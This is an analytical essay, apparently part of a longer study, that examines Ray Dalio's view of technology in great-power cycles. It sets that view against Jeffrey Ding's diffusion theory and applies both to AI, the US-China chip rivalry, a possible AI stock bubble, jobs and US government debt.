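In *The Changing World Order Ch. 7*, a draft chapter on US-China relations, Dalio (2020) names five kinds of war: trade, technology, geopolitical, capital and military. He regards them as parts of one larger conflict. According to a Nordot summary of the draft, the contest over technology matters far more than the one over trade, since the country that comes out ahead in technology is likely to prevail economically and militarily too. Dalio thought the United States was ahead overall but losing its lead.

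This is the study's strongest claim for the importance of technology. It is hard to reconcile with Dalio's statement, also from 2020, that gradual gains in productivity don't cause big shifts in power, unless he meant one country's lead in the claim and worldwide progress in the statement.

Even this chapter gives weight to forces other than technology. The Nordot summary also says that the United States' greatest power comes from printing the world's money, and that the struggles within each country are bigger and more important than those between them. A country that won the technology war could still lose its position through debt or civil conflict.

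Technology has a mixed record in deciding wars. The First Opium War is a clear case of better technology winning, but the Song dynasty and early twentieth-century Germany were both technologically strong and lost to enemies with better armies or more resources.

Technology can also cause a war. In the draft, Dalio warns that cutting China off from essential technologies would be a major escalation, and notes that the United States cut off Japan's oil shortly before the two went to war in 1941. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A year later, Dalio told investors that "the technology war isn't going away", as Fortune (2023) reported. The restrictions have not led to a military war, but he had predicted only a higher risk of one.

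Dalio's most recent account of the rivalry gives the main role to a test of strength in the external order rather than to technology. In June 2026, after a trip to Beijing, he wrote that there had been "a big shift in the world order" within a few months. According to Fortune (2026), he said the catalyst was the American handling of Iran's seizure of the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage for oil exports from the Persian Gulf.

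### Jeffrey Ding's alternative

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a more precise theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues against the "leading sectors" view, in which a country rises by dominating a few new industries. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, summarized that view when he wrote that great powers have historically become dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

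Ding thinks diffusion matters more. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses across most of the economy and make other inventions more valuable. Electricity is a standard example. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarizes his claim that broad adoption, rather than dominance in a few industries, determines which countries rise.

A country that adopts a technology widely can gain more from it than the country that invented it. For example, if one country invented a machine that doubles output but used it in only 5 percent of its economy, its total output would rise by 5 percent. If its rival copied an inferior version that raises output by half and used it in 40 percent of its economy, the rival's output would rise by 20 percent.

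Ding tests the idea on three industrial revolutions. In an interview (ECIPE, 2025), he lists the usual leading sectors as British cotton textiles, German chemicals and the consumer electronics in which Japan competed with the United States. He says he found diffusion much more central.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews, covers the cases. In Britain, trade associations supported a large class of engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, which helped mechanisation spread. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, and the leading-sectors view implied that Japan would overtake the United States. It never did; American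 companies adopted computers more widely, and American productivity jumped in the 1990s.

Japan is the most useful of these cases because the two theories make different predictions about it. Ding also tests his idea on a larger group of countries by comparing their software engineering training with how widely they adopted computers.

Ding's theory also explains some cases that fit Dalio's account poorly. Germany's laboratories did not make it the leading power, and China grew rapidly before it was a major inventor. If Ding is right, Dalio's technology gauge measures the wrong thing. It mostly tracks research and invention, so a country's score could stay high while the country fell behind in adopting technology.

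Drezner nevertheless objects that the theory works mainly in hindsight, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. The benefits also take decades to appear, which gives politicians little reason to act. He finds the book "devoid of politics" because it says little about who loses from a new technology and might try to block it.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want a clearer account of which institutions help technology spread, so that a country's success isn't taken as proof that its institutions are good. They also point out that some countries adopt technology very well but never become dominant powers. War or political ambition might come first and drive adoption. This is a problem for Dalio too, and it makes technology look more like a requirement for leadership than a guarantee of it.

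Population may partly explain the Japanese case. David Kang, another reviewer, argues that China is likely to catch up with the United States but that Japan never was. Japan had about half as many people as the United States in the 1980s, so to have a larger economy it would have needed about twice the American output per person, which was very difficult to reach however well it used computers.

Ding's theory favours the United States today, because he told The Wire China that he considers it better than China at spreading key technologies. His evidence includes wider American use of software and stronger training in software engineering. This advantage may not extend to factories, however. ITIF's *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies* (2025) describes China as dominant in robotics and the leader in battery supply.

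China doesn't need to match the United States at adopting technology to have an equally large economy. It has more than four times as many people, so it needs less than a quarter of the output per person. By Dalio's figures, which adjust for lower Chinese prices, China's economy was already larger in 2021. Its output per person was 27 percent of America's, and it produced 23 percent of world output, compared with America's 17 percent.

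## Artificial intelligence as the present case

In an essay from about spring 2023, Dalio gave AI as the latest example of technological change, after the two Industrial Revolutions and computing and the internet. He thought the world was on the brink of one of its greatest changes ever, mainly because of AI, but he was vague about the direction. He expected the other four forces to be painful and said only that technology was "likely to be a big disruptor".

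That September, Fortune (2023) quoted him comparing the new technologies to "going through a time warp". He also said he would rather pick the companies that used them best than the ones that created them. Ding makes a similar argument about countries.

Dalio made stronger claims about AI in 2024. In a January essay for Time, he wrote that AI was turbocharging human intelligence, though he named internal conflict as the year's biggest risk. In December, he told The National that learning and technology had been the most powerful force in history. He called generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, "the greatest invention in all history" (Al-Oraibi, 2024, *AI could be world's greatest invention and most complex challenge*).

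That is his strongest claim, and he was much less sure two months later. In a February 2025 interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), Dalio recalled drawing charts with a ruler and coloured pencils before spreadsheets existed. He guessed that the AI revolution might be 1.25 or 1.5 times as big as the change to spreadsheets, but said he didn't know. He also called acts of nature a bigger force than debt, politics or war, because they had killed more people and toppled more governments. When Dalio calls a force the biggest, he sometimes means that it does the most good over centuries and sometimes that it does the most damage, and neither meaning shows which country will lead.

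In *Ray Dalio on AI*, an excerpt from his book *How Countries Go Broke* (June 2025), Dalio (2025) writes that machine thinking will add to or surpass human thinking in many ways, as machine labour did with human labour in the Industrial Revolutions. He expects "exceptionally big differences" between the countries, companies and investors that use AI well and those that don't. He also warns that it isn't clear how much money AI will earn compared with what it costs.

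At Davos in January 2026, Dalio described human intelligence working together with AI as "one of the greatest inventions, if not the greatest invention" (Estrada, 2026, *Ray Dalio studied 500 years of history*). Because he was describing the combination, this is weaker than what he said in 2024.

In a March essay for Fortune, Dalio (2026) wrote that powerful new technologies and acts of nature had big effects on the monetary, political and geopolitical orders, "and vice versa". He again treats technology as an outside influence on the three big cycles, and his warning is mostly about debt, wealth gaps and conflict. It is reasonable to say that the influence runs both ways, since AI companies need investors to pay for data centres and governments can cut off their supply of chips. But if each force influences all the others, the scheme predicts little until Dalio says which influences are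 stronger.

Dalio says almost nothing about how AI and acts of nature affect each other. In the Diamandis interview, climate is just one of the problems that AI's benefits have to outweigh. He mentions energy for data centres, but as part of the race with China.

### Wealth, money and the AI bubble

Dalio's most detailed argument about AI concerns the stock market. In July 2026, he said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that he saw "classic signs" of a bubble, and he agreed with the investor Jeremy Grantham that it was the biggest in American history (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*).

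The argument depends on a distinction between wealth and money. Suppose a company sells a twentieth of its shares for $50 million. The whole company is now worth $1 billion on paper, although investors have put in only $50 million. The owners feel rich and can borrow against their shares, but they can't spend the rest of their wealth until someone pays money for it.

Problems start when many owners need money at once. In Dalio's example, an investor buys into an AI company for $100 and borrows against the holding, and the price then falls to $25. If the loan was $60, selling everything still leaves the investor $35 short. Lenders demand repayment, so other borrowers have to sell too, which pushes the price down further. Dalio thinks the usual triggers are rising interest rates, which make the loans more expensive, and companies issuing so many new shares that buyers run out. Dong Jing's (董静)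 Chinese account of the interview adds that people then cut their spending and a recession follows.

Technology and debt affect each other. Enthusiasm for AI leads people to borrow, and heavy government borrowing can raise the interest rates that burst the bubble. *Ray Dalio Warns Stocks Are Running Out of Room for Error* (Duprey, October 2026) reported that Dalio saw less room for error in stocks as bond yields climbed and the AI giants spent cash faster than they generated it. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the build-out had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so the cash from their operations no longer covered their investment.

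*Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio* (Pringle, 2026) quotes Conrad DeQuadros, head of economics at Citi Wealth, who is less worried. He points out that profit margins shrank in earlier investment bubbles but are now close to record highs. However, he is describing American companies as a whole, which can do well while a few AI companies spend too much.

Dalio's timing is hard to judge because his warning has no date. In February 2025 he compared the market to 1998 or 1999, but when Diamandis asked whether that left a year and a half of good times, Dalio said his measures weren't so precise.

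He also doesn't think a crash would mean AI is worthless. In a World Economic Forum video from September 2026, he predicted both huge productivity gains and a bubble with "devastating effects on many people". The internet fits this pattern. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology stocks, fell 77 percent from its peak by October 2002, but the web still changed the economy. A crash would not necessarily end the United States' leading position either. Dalio compares the present to 1929 and 2000, and the United States had the world's largest economy after both crashes.

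### Jobs and the division of the gains

AI affects the internal order through jobs and wealth. Dalio told Diamandis it was "virtually certain" that AI would replace a lot of people, but conceded that even this was debatable. Fortune (2025) reported in September that he expected AI and humanoid robots to mostly benefit the top 1 to 10 percent. He questioned whether the world would still need lawyers, accountants and doctors, and called for a "redistribution policy". He expects that without one, wider wealth gaps will turn into political conflict, as in the earlier cycles he describes.

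Job losses from AI have been limited so far. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no clear fall in total employment.

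Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Young Canadians also had more trouble getting hired in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else was probably holding hiring back. The American and French results fit an early stage of what Dalio predicts but are far from the mass replacement he describes.

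The evidence on wealth supports Dalio better. Pringle cites Federal Reserve data for the second quarter of 2026, when the richest 0.1 percent of American households held $16.15 trillion in shares and funds and the poorer half held $0.37 trillion. The richest group owned about 44 times as much, although the poorer half has 500 times as many households. An AI crash would narrow this gap on paper because the rich own most of the shares. It could still increase political anger if ordinary workers lost their jobs in the recession that followed.

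### Can a country keep a lead that others copy in months?

Dalio's views on AI and China seem to conflict. In the Diamandis interview he said that nobody can keep control of technology in public use, but he also repeated his 2020 claim that the winner of the technology war will win the military war. *How Countries Go Broke* estimates that copying a good idea takes about six months. Britain took far longer to absorb Dutch methods, so by Dalio's figures an AI lead should be among the least durable in the history he describes.

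Dalio offers secrecy as a partial solution. Countries can hide a weapon if they try hard enough, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, and he thinks the best way to win is to reveal a weapon that the rival can't counter. But the American advantage lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

A country can also keep its lead by continuing to advance, even if rivals copy too quickly for it to monopolize any one idea for long. A rival that copies everything after six months is always six months behind, and the resulting gap in ability depends on the pace of progress. If AI systems doubled in some useful ability every year, the leader would always be about 1.4 times as capable as the rival, and if they doubled every three months, it would be four times as capable.

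Evidence from late 2026 is consistent with a gap of months between American and Chinese AI. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one independent index on 3 December. This comparison measures the gap between the countries imperfectly, because the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

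Other advantages take longer to copy than software. In June 2025, Dalio thought the United States was ahead in developing the most advanced chips but weak at producing them. He thought China was close behind in advanced chips, better at making simpler ones cheaply, and ahead in applying AI.

He expanded on that last point a year later, at a Forbes conference in New York in June 2026. According to The Times of India, he warned that American AI companies could fall behind because they were so focused on profit. He said that China, which he had visited in April, treated AI more like a public utility, such as water or electricity, and wanted every worker to have it even if companies earned less at first. The newspaper compares this to China's electric car industry, where companies such as BYD expanded rapidly and came to dominate world markets.

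The contrast between the two countries is too simple. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026) that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, so Chinese companies also protect their products. American companies that want profits have good reasons to find as many users as possible. Dalio thinks China is ahead in deployment, but Ding thinks the United States is better at spreading technology. Dalio's remarks rest largely on what he saw and heard in China, and a comparison of how much workers in each country produce with AI would be better evidence.

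Still, if rivals can copy the best models within months, winning the technology war may depend more on widespread use of AI than on owning the best model, as Ding's theory implies.

### Could AI outgrow the debt?

Diamandis asked Dalio whether AI and robots would make countries go broke faster, since people who lose their jobs also spend less. Dalio replied that AI is a tailwind, while debt, conflict at home and abroad, climate and an ageing population are headwinds. He doubted that the tailwind would be strong enough "in the appropriate time". He cited the 1920s as a warning, saying that the decade produced more patents than any earlier period and ended in the Great Depression.

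AI would have to add around 3 percentage points to American growth every year to keep the debt from outgrowing the economy at the deficit Dalio expected. A country's debt stays level relative to its economy when both grow at the same rate. American debt roughly equals one year of national output. At that level, a deficit of 3 percent of output, Dalio's target, requires the economy to grow by about 3 percent a year, including inflation. In early 2025 he expected a deficit of about 7.5 percent if Congress extended its earlier tax cuts, which would require growth of about 8 percent. The economy grew by about 5 percent on this measure in 2024.

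The true requirement is probably somewhat lower because faster growth brings in more tax. That effect would be weaker if AI moved income from wages to profits, which the United States generally taxes more lightly.

Economists disagree widely about how much growth AI will bring. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise productivity by a total of no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used a similar method with different assumptions and got a middle estimate of about 0.7 percentage points every year, roughly ten times as much. Even the higher figure is far short of 3 points, though neither paper is about government debt and both came out before today's much more capable systems.

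In *Assessing the Implications of a Productivity Miracle*, Dalio's former Bridgewater colleagues Jensen, Simon and Moriarty (2023) thought it increasingly likely that the cost of each additional unit of many kinds of mental work would fall close to zero. If that happened across the economy, estimates based on past technologies could be far too low.

Productivity gains from AI haven't clearly shown up in the economic figures yet. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Most of the measurable gain in output so far therefore comes from building data centres and from higher share prices, and a crash could reverse both.

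Most of the money also goes on imports. The Times of India notes that China profits from this indirectly, because it makes circuit boards and other parts for American data centres. Some of the spending meant to keep the United States ahead therefore goes to its main rival.

Dalio is right to worry about timing, but the 1920s are a poor test of whether growth can outpace government debt. The American government owed less than a fifth of a year's output in 1929, and the collapse came through private credit and the banks. A better test is the United States' deficit reduction between 1991 and 1998, which Dalio himself cites. Computers and the internet were spreading at the time, and the government ran surpluses from 1998 to 2001. Tax rises and spending limits also contributed to the improvement. AI might help in the same way if Congress also reduced the deficit, as Dalio recommends, but AI alone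 is unlikely to be enough.

### When the technology does the inventing

In Dalio's typical cycle, a country educates its people and some of them become inventors. His 2024 essay similarly attributes productivity to talented people who work well together, money, and technologies that help those people, and it treats AI as one of those technologies. But AI systems already write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research, so they are starting to take over the inventors' work.

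This would change the cycle in at least two ways. Education would matter less at the start, because a country with enough chips and electricity could add inventors without waiting 20 years for children to grow up. Copying would also become more powerful, because a country that copies an AI researcher can run as many copies as its computers allow, while British shipyards that hired a Dutch designer gained only one designer. That could help rivals catch up quickly, but it could also favour the country with the most computers. If AI speeds up AI research, a six-month lead could become very large.

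Dalio comes close to this point when he writes that machine thinking may surpass human thinking, but he hasn't revised his scheme to account for it. The same excerpt ends by describing inventive people who get capital and use AI as a tool. In June 2025 he expected people to turn to computers for instructions on what to do, but at a closed online meeting in 2026, which the journalist Anna Krasnova attended, he called it dangerous to use AI that way and advised investors to debate with it instead.

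Dalio's fears about the control of AI are mainly about what people will do with it. He told Diamandis that he didn't expect anyone to regulate or control AI, because no law binds countries that are competing to win by any means. At the 2026 meeting he said that machines could become far more intelligent while people became no wiser, and that people might use AI to destroy each other. Both warnings belong to the external order. He doesn't discuss AI systems that act against the wishes of the people who run them, and that danger has no obvious place in his five forces, because he treats technology as something people use.
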